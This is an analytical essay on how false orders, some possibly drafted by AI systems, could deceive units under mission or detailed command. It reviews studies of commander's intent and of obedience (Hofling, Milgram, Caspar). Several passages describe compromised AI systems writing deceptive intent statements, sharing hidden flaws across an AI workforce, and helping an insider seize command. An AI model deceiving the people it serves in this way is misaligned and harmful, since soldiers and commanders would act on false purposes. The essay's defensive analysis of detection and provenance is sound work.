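Recipients can protect themselves if they also know the purpose from a source that the author of the order doesn't control. If the battalion commander told his company commanders in person two days ago what the bridge was for, an AI system that drafted a new intent last night can't change what they remember. It also can't alter copies of earlier written orders that they kept outside the system. But what they know may become outdated, and because purposes do sometimes change, a deceiver can always claim that this one has.

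Subordinates can also check an order against the law, which no headquarters can rewrite. An order to shoot prisoners is unlawful whatever the statement of intent contains, so a subordinate can recognise it as wrong without knowing the plan. This check exposes only a small share of false orders, however, because acts such as blowing up a bridge in wartime or marching a platoon to the wrong hill are usually lawful.

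Personal acquaintance helps with more ordinary orders. The captain in the Marine Corps story believes the pilot's unlikely report of an enemy column because the two were classmates, and would have thought anybody else crazy or lost. The Marine Corps values such informal channels as a backup to the official ones. But they may be weakest in large-scale combat, when the force needs them most. The U.S. Army expects units to regroup so often in such combat that commanders have to assume a basic level of trust in people they have never worked with.

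Questions at a face-to-face briefing can also help. If the commander has merely approved a paragraph somebody else wrote, asking "Why doesn't brigade need the crossing any more?" may show that he doesn't know. If the deceiver has thoroughly convinced him, he will have an answer, and the meeting will make the false intent more believable. The company commander then needs to check with somebody who got their information elsewhere, such as an officer at brigade.

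Commanders can also look for trouble themselves, using what the Marine Corps calls a directed telescope, in which a trusted officer observes selected events and reports straight to the commander. An officer sent to the river would find 3rd Platoon sinking a ferry that nobody at battalion had mentioned. The Marine Corps cautions that subordinates may see this as spying, which damages the trust that mission command relies on.

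Who controls a target's sources matters more than how many there are. The deception manual calls this Jones' dilemma, after the British scientist Reginald Victor Jones. A target with more channels for confirming the real situation is harder to deceive, but the more of those channels the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the deception. Five confirmations that all come from one staff system could therefore mislead a company commander more than a single message would. In the extreme case, which Lamport and colleagues describe, every message from the commander to a lieutenant has to pass through traitors, and nothing can guarantee that the lieutenant gets the real order.

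AI systems that look separate may not be independent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that an entire AI workforce could derive from just a few compromised systems. If brigade uses one AI tool to check orders that battalion drafted with another, both tools could have the same hidden flaw. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that personnel be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. This information wouldn't expose a false purpose, but it would let the company commander see whether one model had drafted both the order and the intent. If so, the match between them would be very weak evidence that the order was genuine.

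### Holding the centre

Under detailed command, a deceiver doesn't need to invent a purpose for a false order, because recipients don't expect one. He can divide a harmful operation into tasks that each look routine, and no recipient will know enough to recognize the operation.

A deceiver also benefits from the habit of obedience. The U.S. Marine Corps associates detailed command with authoritarian leadership, which it thinks can produce rapid obedience but often leaves subordinates highly dependent on their leader and lacking initiative. The Marine Corps is hardly neutral here, but a style that needs strict obedience to work presumably has to train people to obey.

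Other units' behaviour may strengthen the habit of obeying. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), drawing on research into coups, notes that whether units comply depends partly on visible signs of control and on the support people expect others to give. A deceiver inside the real headquarters has its network and staff, and each unit that obeys makes him look more firmly in charge to the next.

Detailed command makes the centre very valuable to whoever holds it. Quinlivan (1999) quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take control of the rest from the government. This works only if the rest responds to whoever controls that segment, and detailed command trains a force to do that. A company used to mission command would at least expect an order to come with a reason.

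Still, a deceiver at the centre has to keep sending orders. Keith Stewart's *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* describes armies that use detailed command, such as China's and the former Soviet Union's, as issuing "regular, detailed orders". If the orders stop, most of what the deceiver wants done stops too, and each new order gives somebody another chance to notice the deception.

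Suppose, again with invented figures and independent messages, that each message has a 2% chance of exposing an insider and a 10% chance of exposing an outsider. Suppose also that a false intent takes three messages and a false operation under detailed command takes thirty. The chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance for each message and n is the number of messages. The insider's chance of exposure is about 6% with three messages and 45% with thirty. The outsider's is about 27% with three and 96% with thirty.

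The outsider also doesn't receive the units' reports, so his thirtieth instruction may send a platoon forward from a position it left an hour ago. An insider sees the reports, but a human insider would struggle to write believable instructions for dozens of platoons while doing his normal job. An AI system would struggle less. The tool Lajeunesse and colleagues used turned twenty minutes of a planner's talk into a first draft of a brigade order in half an hour.

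Repetition could also dull the recipients' suspicion, so the thirtieth message may be safer for the deceiver than the first. The U.S. Army's deception manual notes that people often miss small changes even when they add up to a large one. Before three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest in February 1942, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. Gradual change would also weaken the protection of strict routine, because the routine itself would shift. Not every deception needs a long series of messages, since a single one is enough to lose the bridge.

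Detailed command makes the force depend on the centre, which limits the damage once somebody exposes the deceiver. If the battalion commander cuts the deceiver off, the companies stop roughly where the last false order left them, then obey the commander's own orders as readily as they obeyed the false ones. Under mission command, he would have to find each company that was acting on the false intent and persuade it to give up a plan it had made itself. However, the enemy may have wanted only the halt that detailed command produces while headquarters restores control.

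### Two styles against two deceivers

In the Bayes example, 40% of false orders looked normal to recipients under mission command, and 85% did under detailed command. If the checks on details and purpose are independent, the chance that a false order passes both is this share multiplied by the chance that the deceiver gets the details right. An outsider's false order passes both checks 20% of the time under mission command and 9% under detailed command. An insider's passes 39% of the time under mission command and 77% under detailed command. On these numbers, detailed command is safer against outsiders and mission command is safer against insiders.

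Both results could reverse if the share of false orders that fit the purpose isn't 40%. An outsider who doesn't know the purpose will probably fall below that share, and below about 18% mission command is safer against him too. An insider knows the purpose and should exceed 40%, but above about 79% mission command loses its advantage against him. If he wrote the intent himself, nearly all his orders will fit it, and about 97% of them will pass. The comparison for insiders therefore depends mostly on whether recipients know the purpose from a source the insider doesn't control.

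| | Mission command | Detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | He has few details to get wrong but must guess the purpose. If subordinates accept a false intent, they extend the damage themselves, even out of contact. | He has many details to get wrong, unless he has captured the plan. He must also keep sending orders without seeing the units' reports. |
| Insider | Recipients can catch him if they know the purpose from a source he doesn't control. If he writes both the order and the intent, the purpose check reassures them. | Details hardly hinder him, and nobody expects a reason. He must keep issuing instructions, and the force stalls when somebody cuts him off. |

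## Experiments on whether subordinates understand their commander's intent

Recipients can check an order against its purpose only if they understand that purpose. Researchers have been testing whether officers do since the 1990s, and the officers have done worse than one would expect from mission-command doctrine.

### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, ran the best-known study and described it in the journal *Military Review* in 2000. The commanders of four active battalions received a brigade order, adapted from a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion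 commander. They thought the point was to practise writing orders.

Shattuck then gave them two surprise situation reports. In one, something stopped the companies from carrying out their task, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished the task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases the intent statement contained enough information to guide them. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do and compared this with the company commanders' own answers.

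Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses as matching their intent. After reviewing the company commanders' recorded reasoning, Shattuck rejected six of the 17. Three officers had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck. Another three had proposed something substantially different, which the battalion commander accepted because they were "thinking along the right lines".

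| What counts as a match | Responses out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted it | 17 | 53% |
| He accepted it, and it wasn't luck | 14 | 44% |
| He accepted it, it wasn't luck, and the action was really the same | 11 | 34% |

Later writers usually quote the 34%. Keith Stewart, in Stouffer and Farley's collection, thinks this figure is too harsh. Shattuck counted whether subordinates chose the same action as their commander, whereas mission command only requires an action that serves the intent. The three officers on "the right lines" may have met that standard, and so may some of the 15 whose answers the battalion commanders rejected. Stewart describes a fairer test, in which the senior commander judges only whether the orders use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. It had not been tried when he wrote.

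The sample is also small. If all 32 responses were independent, the true share could plausibly lie between about 20% and 52%. The real uncertainty is wider because the responses came from 16 officers in four battalions and so weren't independent.

The officers who matched their commander began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who didn't match generally didn't refer to the statement at all. Some stuck to their assigned task even when an event elsewhere on the battlefield endangered its purpose. Others waited for more information, or planned a move they had no time to finish. In some cases the officer and the commander disagreed about what a term such as "delay" meant.

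An officer who never reads the intent statement won't check orders against the commander's purpose, however well the statement is written. An officer who sticks to the assigned task regardless of that purpose is about as easy to deceive as one under detailed command. If two officers understand "delay" differently, a genuine order can look odd.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had worked for them longer did better. This counts somewhat against the idea that personal acquaintance protects a force against false orders, though with only 16 officers the study could have detected only a large effect.

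Every order in the study was genuine, so none of these percentages measures how often officers detect false orders, and the 34% can't replace the 60% assumed in the Bayes example. The real detection rate could be higher, because working out what a commander would want next is harder than noticing that an order defeats his purpose. The company commander at the bridge may not know what her battalion commander would want if she took it two hours early without a fight, but still see that blowing it up would strand the tanks. The rate could also be lower, because nobody was trying to mislead Shattuck's officers. Researchers could measure it by slipping a false order in among the situation reports and counting how many company commanders query it, but nobody seems to have published such a version of the exercise.

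### Telling true intent from false

Andrew Leggatt came closer to testing a purpose check during Multinational Experiment 3, a large exercise with a headquarters spread across several countries. According to Stewart, more than 100 participants read short statements and marked each one true or false in light of the commander's intent. The exercise commander, a US Marine Corps major general, helped word the statements and chose six for each of the four days of testing.

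Philip Farrell's *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* analysed data from the same exercise. Participants judged about 70% of the statements correctly, compared with about half expected from guessing, and their performance stayed level across the four days.

That accuracy would produce many false alarms. If people made errors equally often on true and false statements, and judged orders as accurately as they judged statements, they would find 70% of false orders odd, which is better than the Bayes example assumed, but also 30% of genuine ones. With one false order in 1,000, an order that seemed odd would have a 0.23% chance of being false, compared with 1.2% in the example. Officers on operations would presumably do better, because they can stay silent about orders that seem only slightly strange, whereas Leggatt's participants had to answer every time.

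Teams that were organisationally closer to the commander were better than the others at rejecting false statements, but no better at recognising true ones. Leggatt's analysis suggests that they tended to answer "false" when unsure. That tendency alone would presumably have made them reject more true statements too, which they didn't, so they probably also understood more. Stewart suggests that commanders mostly tell people what they want and seldom what they don't want, so recognising a false statement takes knowledge the commander never spelled out. If so, the people best placed to spot a false order work near the commander, while units further away have to rely on a paragraph of written intent.

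Participants from countries where English wasn't the main language did significantly worse but were just as confident. In a coalition, some of the people most likely to fail to spot a false order may therefore feel no need to ask about it.

Better equipment doesn't necessarily help. In a joint experiment by the United States and Singapore, which Stewart also reviews, teams with more sophisticated command software judged such statements worse than teams with basic tools, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

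In an Australian exercise, Peter Murphy gave commanders and their subordinates brief scenarios and asked them to rank four possible reactions. In one scenario, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with each other and disagreed with their superior. This is a single case, but it shows how the eight units that all receive part of a false order could share a misunderstanding. If the company commander asks her neighbour about a strange order and he finds it sensible, he may have misread the intent in the same way.

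One experiment, reported in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner and colleagues, 2007), did vary how much the intent statement prescribed, using a simulated law-enforcement task. According to *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, some statements specified the commander's preferred actions, while others explained the values for choosing between actions, such as how to weigh risk and cost. The researchers compared how commanders and subordinates ranked the possible actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the rankings agreed more closely if the statement had explained the values.

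This is some of the best evidence that the mission style gives subordinates a sounder basis for a purpose check. A false order usually arrives as an unexpected change, and a list of preferred actions is little help in a situation it doesn't cover. But the participants only chose between actions themselves. They didn't have to judge whether someone else's instruction was authentic, and a commander's apparent authority might have swayed that judgment.

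### What intent statements leave out

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, analysed the intent statements of army units in a 1993 paper. He later listed seven kinds of information that help people understand what someone wants from them. *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)* (Batista, 2008) gives these as the purpose of the task, a picture of the desired outcome, the steps of the plan, the reasons for the plan, the main decisions that may come up, the outcomes to avoid, and any constraints.

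Klein called the outcomes to avoid "anti-goals", and they are probably the most useful of the seven for exposing a false order. If the battalion commander had added "whatever happens, the bridge must not come down", the company commander could see the conflict without inferring anything about tanks. But Stewart reports that only five of the 35 US Army statements in Klein's analysis contained an anti-goal. Murphy's Australian officers rated anti-goals the least important of eight features. Researchers also asked 103 British military personnel what an intent statement should include, and no equivalent category emerged from the answers.

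Many statements apparently lacked the purpose too. Matthew Rolls, in *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), writes that the mission's purpose appeared in only 19% of Klein's sample, all from units training at the US Army's National Training Center. Accounts of the sample's size differ. Rolls and Stewart give 35 statements, while Shattuck gave 97, which Holder repeats. They seem to describe the same collection, because Rolls, Shattuck and Holder all put the shortest statement at 21 words and the longest at 484. But 19% is impossible with 35 statements, since six would be 17% and seven would be 20%, whereas 18 out of 97 rounds to 19%. Either Klein based this result on the larger number, or the 19% is a share of something else, such as all the items of information he counted.

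A missing purpose also doesn't prove that the units didn't know it, as the mission statement elsewhere in the order may have included it. Subordinates can sometimes learn it by asking. Shattuck quotes a long written intent from a brigade commander at the training centre, who took pride in such statements. Most of it told each unit where to go and what to do. When a battalion commander asked at a later briefing what his unit's mission was, the brigade commander replied, somewhat frustrated, that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. This reply was arguably the better statement of intent, and much easier to compare with a later order.

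Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, concludes that armies should abolish the separate intent paragraph. He had earlier proposed limiting it to the purpose and the desired end state. Jon Cox, another Canadian officer, agreed that many intent statements were poor but blamed bad writing, and warned that Rolls's approach would limit flexibility and might add to the confusion. Rolls now wants the purpose in the mission statement and a reason attached to each task given to a subordinate unit. He points out that Canadian doctrine still had no intent paragraph in 1991, and that the "intention" Field Marshal Slim insisted on drafting was what armies now call the mission statement. The Canadian Army Journal's *Short Bursts* page, where the article appeared, lists no reply from Cox.

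The history shows that armies can fight without an intent paragraph, but not that their junior officers understood the purpose, because nobody tested them. Rolls also cites Shattuck's 34% figure, but that study partly counts against him, because the intent statements contained enough information and the officers who went wrong generally hadn't referred to them. But officers who read the intent carefully may be better officers, who would have found the purpose wherever the commander put it.

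The reasons attached to tasks are the strongest part of Rolls's proposal for catching false orders. In his sample order, a company seizes a crossing so that another battalion can pass through. The company commander would immediately have grounds to query an instruction to destroy the crossing. However, doctrine tells commanders to prepare the intent paragraph personally, and if that paragraph disappears, a staff officer or an AI system could end up drafting every statement of purpose in the order. Slim's habit would prevent this if commanders kept it up.

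### An hour of "what if"

Deliberate practice can also teach subordinates how their commander thinks. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) reports a test of a folding card that fits in a cargo pocket and guides a company commander through a conversation. The commander describes a situation, asks a series of "what if" questions, and discusses how the subordinates' answers and reasoning compare with his or her own.

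The researchers tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Participants spent about 25 minutes learning it, and the leaders then discussed two scenarios with their teams for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leaders' significantly more closely than before, and 70% of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent.

The design was weak. The study had no comparison group that spent the hour talking about something else. The researchers had put many of the teams together at random and picked their leaders, so almost any conversation might have brought the answers closer together. They also tested people immediately afterwards, using a questionnaire instead of a surprise like Shattuck's.

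Even so, the result could help explain why length of service made no visible difference in Shattuck's study. A captain can work for the same colonel for over a year without hearing what the colonel would do about a blocked road, though he could find out in an hour by asking. Shattuck proposed a similar exercise, in which a battalion's executive officer films the commander and the subordinates reasoning separately about the same surprises, then reviews the recordings with them.

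### Piecing together a hidden plot

Mission command also relies on neighbours exchanging what they know. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California studied a similar exchange with a computer game called ELICIT, in which players act as intelligence analysts and try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what and where the target is, and when the attack will happen. In the standard game, 17 players receive four clues each over the first ten minutes, and nobody can solve the problem alone. Units face a similar problem when a deceiver splits a harmful operation into tasks that look routine.

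In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) compared hierarchical groups with "Edge" groups, which spread information and authority among all their members. The Edge groups did better under some conditions and on some measures. Both types learned at the same rate, though the Edge groups' results were more erratic. Groups that switched from hierarchy to Edge did as well as before or better, while those that switched the other way did worse at first and then recovered. If this carries over to armies, a force that tightens central control as soon as it suspects an infiltrator may temporarily become worse at finding one.

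Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, added suspicion as a variable. Their 136 participants were graduate students, mostly military officers and government employees. The researchers told some groups that their members were capable and shared information freely. They told others that people in previous sessions had released false information, and warned them to "be wary of moles and free-riders". Trust mattered more in some structures than in others, groups didn't always need high trust to do well, and rigid hierarchy kept groups from getting the full benefit of trust. Their later article, *If You Can't Trust, Stick to Hierarchy*, reports that hierarchical groups performed well below flexible ones, despite its title. The participants worked in groups of 17, which gave only eight groups for four combinations of trust and structure, so one unusually strong or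 weak group could have shifted the results considerably.

The experiment also couldn't show whether suspicion helps players catch a deceiver. ELICIT's clues are all true, and Powley and Nissen created mistrust only through what they told the players. Players could do worse by doubting an honest colleague, but they had no planted lies to find, so the game could measure only how suspicion harms a group.

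## Experiments on obedience to improper orders

A subordinate who sees that an order is wrong may still carry it out. Since the 1960s psychologists have measured how often this happens, usually by having someone in authority tell people to do harm and counting how many obey. In most of these experiments the authority is genuine and the harm is obvious, so they test whether people resist a bad order, not whether they detect a false one. The experiment that most closely resembles a false order took place in a hospital.

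### Two telephone orders

In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone nurses on their wards. He introduced himself as a doctor under a made-up name, told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, and said he would sign for it later. Astroten didn't exist, but the researchers had left a bottle with that label in the drug cabinet. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give the dose.

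Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* lists several reasons the nurses had to refuse. They had never met the caller and couldn't confirm that he was a doctor. Hospital rules didn't allow medication on a telephone instruction, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum printed on the box. About half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose.

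The call was a false-source order, and the rule against telephone orders should have protected the nurses from it. But they explained afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nurses didn't obey. An army's authentication rules could decay in the same way if senior officers took every request for a code word as an insult. The result also weakens the argument that detailed orders protect a force by giving a forger more facts to get wrong, because many of the nurses saw that the order contradicted the exact figure on the box.

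People also predict their own behaviour badly. When the researchers asked 33 other nurses what they would do, 31 said they would not comply, Simply Psychology reports. Soldiers' survey answers about refusing orders deserve similar caution.

Rank and Jacobson tried a similar order in 1977, but for Valium, a tranquilliser the nurses knew, and let them talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 95% to 11%, but familiarity and consultation changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. By most accounts, the 1977 caller also used the name of a real doctor on the staff, which may have made the order more convincing but told the nurses whom to ring back. The studies took place in different hospitals a decade apart, and nurses may have become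 more willing to challenge doctors in the meantime.

Mission command tries to give subordinates both advantages that the 1977 nurses had. A company commander who knows what a demolition would do and can ask Company C about it is in much the same position as a nurse who is familiar with Valium and can ask the colleague beside her.

The two studies also show how much the willingness to act matters. If the one nurse who refused Hofling's caller noticed the overdose, then about 12 nurses noticed it and one of them, or 8%, acted. In the Bayes example, recipients under mission command noticed 60% of false orders. If they acted on only 8% of those, the force would stop 5% of all false orders. A detailed-command force that noticed 15% but acted on 89% of those, the rate at which the 1977 nurses refused, would stop 13%. Soldiers won't behave exactly like nurses, but noticing four times as many false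 orders gives a force no advantage if its soldiers act on their suspicions a quarter as often.

Feeling responsible may make people more likely to refuse an improper order. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about the last time they had carried out or defied a doctor's order that they thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, nurses who had refused and nurses who had complied differed in how responsible they felt. However, the nurses were relying on memory, and those who had complied may prefer to remember the decision as the doctor's.

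### When the authority leaves the room

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. Each participant acted as a "teacher" who gave a "learner" what seemed to be electric shocks for wrong answers, rising to 450 volts, while an experimenter told the teacher to go on. The learner was an actor. Textbooks usually quote a version in which 25 of 40 participants went all the way, but Milgram ran 23 versions with very different results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the counts, including these:

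| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter stays in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge obedience | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
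| Experimenter puts a fellow teacher in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Fellow teacher suggests shocks without that authority | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Obedience fell by almost two-thirds when the experimenter left the participant with only a phone number. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* describes this version as orders by telephone, although in the 2014 summary the experimenter told the participant to carry on alone before he left. Distance may weaken an order, but nearly all of Hofling's nurses obeyed one given by telephone. Habit is a likely reason for the difference. The nurses took telephone orders all the time, whereas Milgram's participants had begun with an experimenter in the room. Soldiers regularly take orders by radio, so they probably resemble the nurses in this respect.

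Disagreement between authorities had a similar effect. Scientific American reports that nobody went to 450 volts when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions, whereas the table lists four people who did. The discrepancy probably arises because the experiment had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, so Nick Haslam and colleagues counted the second. If brigade tells the company commander to keep the bridge and battalion tells her to blow it up, she can stop without defying everyone above her. Such a disagreement is more likely to help under mission command, because she already knows what brigade wants.

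Obedience fell to 10% when fellow teachers refused. When fellow teachers urged the participant on, it rose by only four people in 40, which could be chance. One company that openly refuses a false order may therefore do more to stop it than several obedient companies do to spread it.

The most obedient participants were those who read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks. A staff officer who corrects the map references in a false order and forwards it contributes to the harm in a similarly indirect way. Participants also obeyed a fellow teacher whom the experimenter had put in charge. Over half continued to the maximum shock, compared with a fifth when the fellow teacher only made suggestions. An order drafted by someone with no rank could gain authority in the same way once a commander approves it.

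When participants were free to choose the voltage, only one in 40 went to the maximum. This is encouraging for mission command, which lets subordinates choose the method. But those participants had no goal that required high voltages, whereas a company commander who has accepted a false purpose may conclude that she has to destroy a bridge to achieve it.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) point out in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that an average of about 55% of Milgram's participants completed the experiment when they could stop only by confronting the experimenter, compared with about 11% when they could stop without a clash. Fear of appearing rude may explain some of the obedience. If so, a routine back-brief could succeed where a rule about refusing orders fails, because a subordinate can use it to mention a doubt without openly defying anyone.

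### "You have no other choice"

When a participant hesitated, Milgram's experimenter used four set prompts in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on", which is the only one of the four that is plainly an order.

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, repeated the experiment in a shortened form in 2009, stopping at 150 volts. With Girgis and Manning, he then analysed how participants had responded to the prompts. After the first prompt, 64% continued, compared with 46% after the second, 10% after the third and none after the fourth. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, adds that participants who felt responsible for their actions were the least likely to continue. Those who voiced concern for the learner needed more prompting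 but were just as likely to deliver the shock.

Milgram's participants heard the fourth prompt only after resisting the other three, so it may have failed because those who heard it were stubborn. Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), avoided this problem by giving each person only one of the prompts. (Alexander Haslam, who led this study, is not the Nick Haslam who counted Milgram's results.) They told 100 online volunteers that the study would help neuroscientists understand how people associate words with images. The volunteers had to pick a negative word for each of 30 pictured groups of people, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family out walking, and saw their prompt after every picture.

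| Prompt (25 people each) | Average stopping point, out of 30 | Reached the last picture | Finished the questionnaire afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The appeal to the experiment's needs did best on every measure. The researchers see this as evidence for "engaged followership", the theory that people do unpleasant things for an authority because they identify with its cause. In a later restaging of Milgram's experiments, Haslam, Reicher and Millard also found that participants who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave higher shocks (*Shock Treatment*, 2015).

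The 2014 results don't quite justify the researchers' conclusion that "people do not naturally obey orders". The bare order did worst on two measures, but more people reached the last picture with it than with the polite request, and on that measure the gap between the bare order and the appeal to the experiment wasn't statistically significant. The independent judges who classified the prompts rated them in exactly the same pattern as references to science and as justifications, so the experiment can't distinguish devotion to science from a simple wish to have a reason. Milgram's wider results show that direction matters too. Nick Haslam and colleagues found that people were more likely to go to the maximum voltage when the experimenter explicitly told them to raise it.

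Grzyb and Dolinski reject the theory more broadly. They object that the online volunteers harmed nobody, faced no moral dilemma and felt no real pressure from an authority. They also think people can hear a polite request from a professor as an order, and that the fourth prompt failed partly because it broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. They cite a newer experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. If that result holds up, a deceiver doesn't need an inspiring purpose as long as the purpose is plausible.

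They prefer Milgram's own explanation, that people under authority enter an "agentic state" in which they act as its instruments and feel less responsible. In their own experiment, 40 participants tested and punished a learner as usual, while another 40 taught him first, which should have made them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Four people in the first group and nine in the second refused to finish. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experimenter had to prompt the second group significantly more often.

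### How soldiers experience orders

Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have studied obedience among soldiers by measuring their sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own acts. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they act voluntarily, so the researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) let participants give a partner real, painful shocks in exchange for money. Sometimes participants chose freely which key to press, and sometimes the experimenter told them. Each key press, whether it gave a shock or not, produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and participants estimated the delay.

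The first study compared 38 first-year Belgian officer cadets with 39 civilian students. Orders reduced the civilians' sense of agency but had no clear effect on the cadets, whose sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. It didn't matter whether a captain in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

A second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. When participants chose freely, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency than the privates, but when the experimenter gave orders, the groups no longer differed significantly. If officer training strengthens the sense of agency, the benefit seems to depend on having a decision to make. This would favour mission orders, which leave subordinates more to decide, but it would also suggest that training does little to preserve an officer's sense of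 agency under a direct command.

The researchers compared different people at one point in time, so they can't prove that training caused the difference. Education could also explain it, since the senior cadets had master's degrees, whereas privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The difference seems unlikely to come from cadets with a weak sense of agency leaving the army, because those who left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

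Giving orders also seems to weaken a person's sense of agency. In the experiments in *Only giving orders?*, it was weaker in people who commanded someone else to deliver a shock than in people who acted freely themselves. The person who passes an order down and the person who carries it out may therefore both feel that the act is somebody else's and so be less likely to stop a false order.

The 2020 studies couldn't test whether a stronger sense of agency helps soldiers refuse orders, because hardly anyone refused. In one of two newer studies on the subject, Caspar and three colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of officer cadets and civilians as they made free and ordered choices. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* reports that the study was small, with only 19 cadets and 24 civilians. Orders reduced the sense of agency about as much in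 cadets as in civilians, according to Lehmann in *Discover* magazine.

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, with 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies, so the researchers explicitly told participants that they didn't have to follow instructions. Each participant did two runs, each with 80 orders to shock a partner and 40 orders not to. In one run, 62% of the cadets and 75% of the civilians refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of the trials, and in the other, 66% of the cadets and 71% of the civilians did.

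Cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more often (a moderate correlation of 0.43). The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, and the cadets' sense of agency was lower when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. Military habit may not explain the difference between the groups. Participants earned five cents for every shock they gave. The civilians kept the money, but cadets aren't allowed to earn extra income in working hours, so by obeying they raised money for a charity or similar organisation of their choice.

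### A purpose can disarm as well as warn

Mission command cultivates competence, consultation and a feeling of responsibility, all of which seemed to make people in these experiments less compliant. But it also gives subordinates a purpose to believe in, and people who believed in a purpose were often more willing to do something they disliked.

The stated purposes of these experiments were often false. Milgram's participants thought they were helping him study memory and learning, when he was studying obedience. Alexander Haslam's volunteers thought they were helping neuroscientists, until he and his colleagues told them the truth at the end. Each request came from a real researcher, as a false-purpose order comes from a real headquarters. The participants had no independent way to check what the researchers told them.

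The nurses in 1977 did have a check independent of the caller, because they already knew about Valium and their colleagues had no part in the call. The conflict is therefore smaller than it first appears. What a subordinate already knows helps her question an order, while a reason given with the order may mostly help to persuade her. A deceiver who imitates a mission order will include a reason. A company commander who expects every order to include one may be less wary of an order that does, unless her training has taught her to compare the reason with something else she knows.

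Orders given without reasons may still work in armies that use detailed command. Milgram's participants were civilians who resented being bossed about, and one answered the fourth prompt with "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America". Soldiers who receive such orders every day have much less cause to find one offensive or strange.

Feeling responsible could also make people either more or less likely to stop. The participants who stopped felt responsible for what they were doing to another person, but a subordinate who feels responsible for achieving a goal may continue despite her doubts.

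### From the ward to the battlefield

None of these experiments compared mission command with detailed command, so they can suggest how each style might affect obedience but not how large the effect would be. Participants could tell that something was wrong from a learner's screams or a label showing that the ordered dose was too high. Soldiers often lack such a clue, because lawful military orders also regularly cause death and destruction.

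Soldiers also risk far more by disobeying than Milgram's volunteers, who faced only an awkward moment if they walked out. A soldier who wrongly refuses a genuine order may be punished or get comrades killed, which should make soldiers more obedient. On the other hand, armies teach soldiers that they must refuse unlawful orders, and a company commander has years of experience with orders, whereas Milgram's participants were new to their situation. The nurses are a better comparison because they were doing their real jobs under real superiors, but the two hospital studies included only 40 of them.

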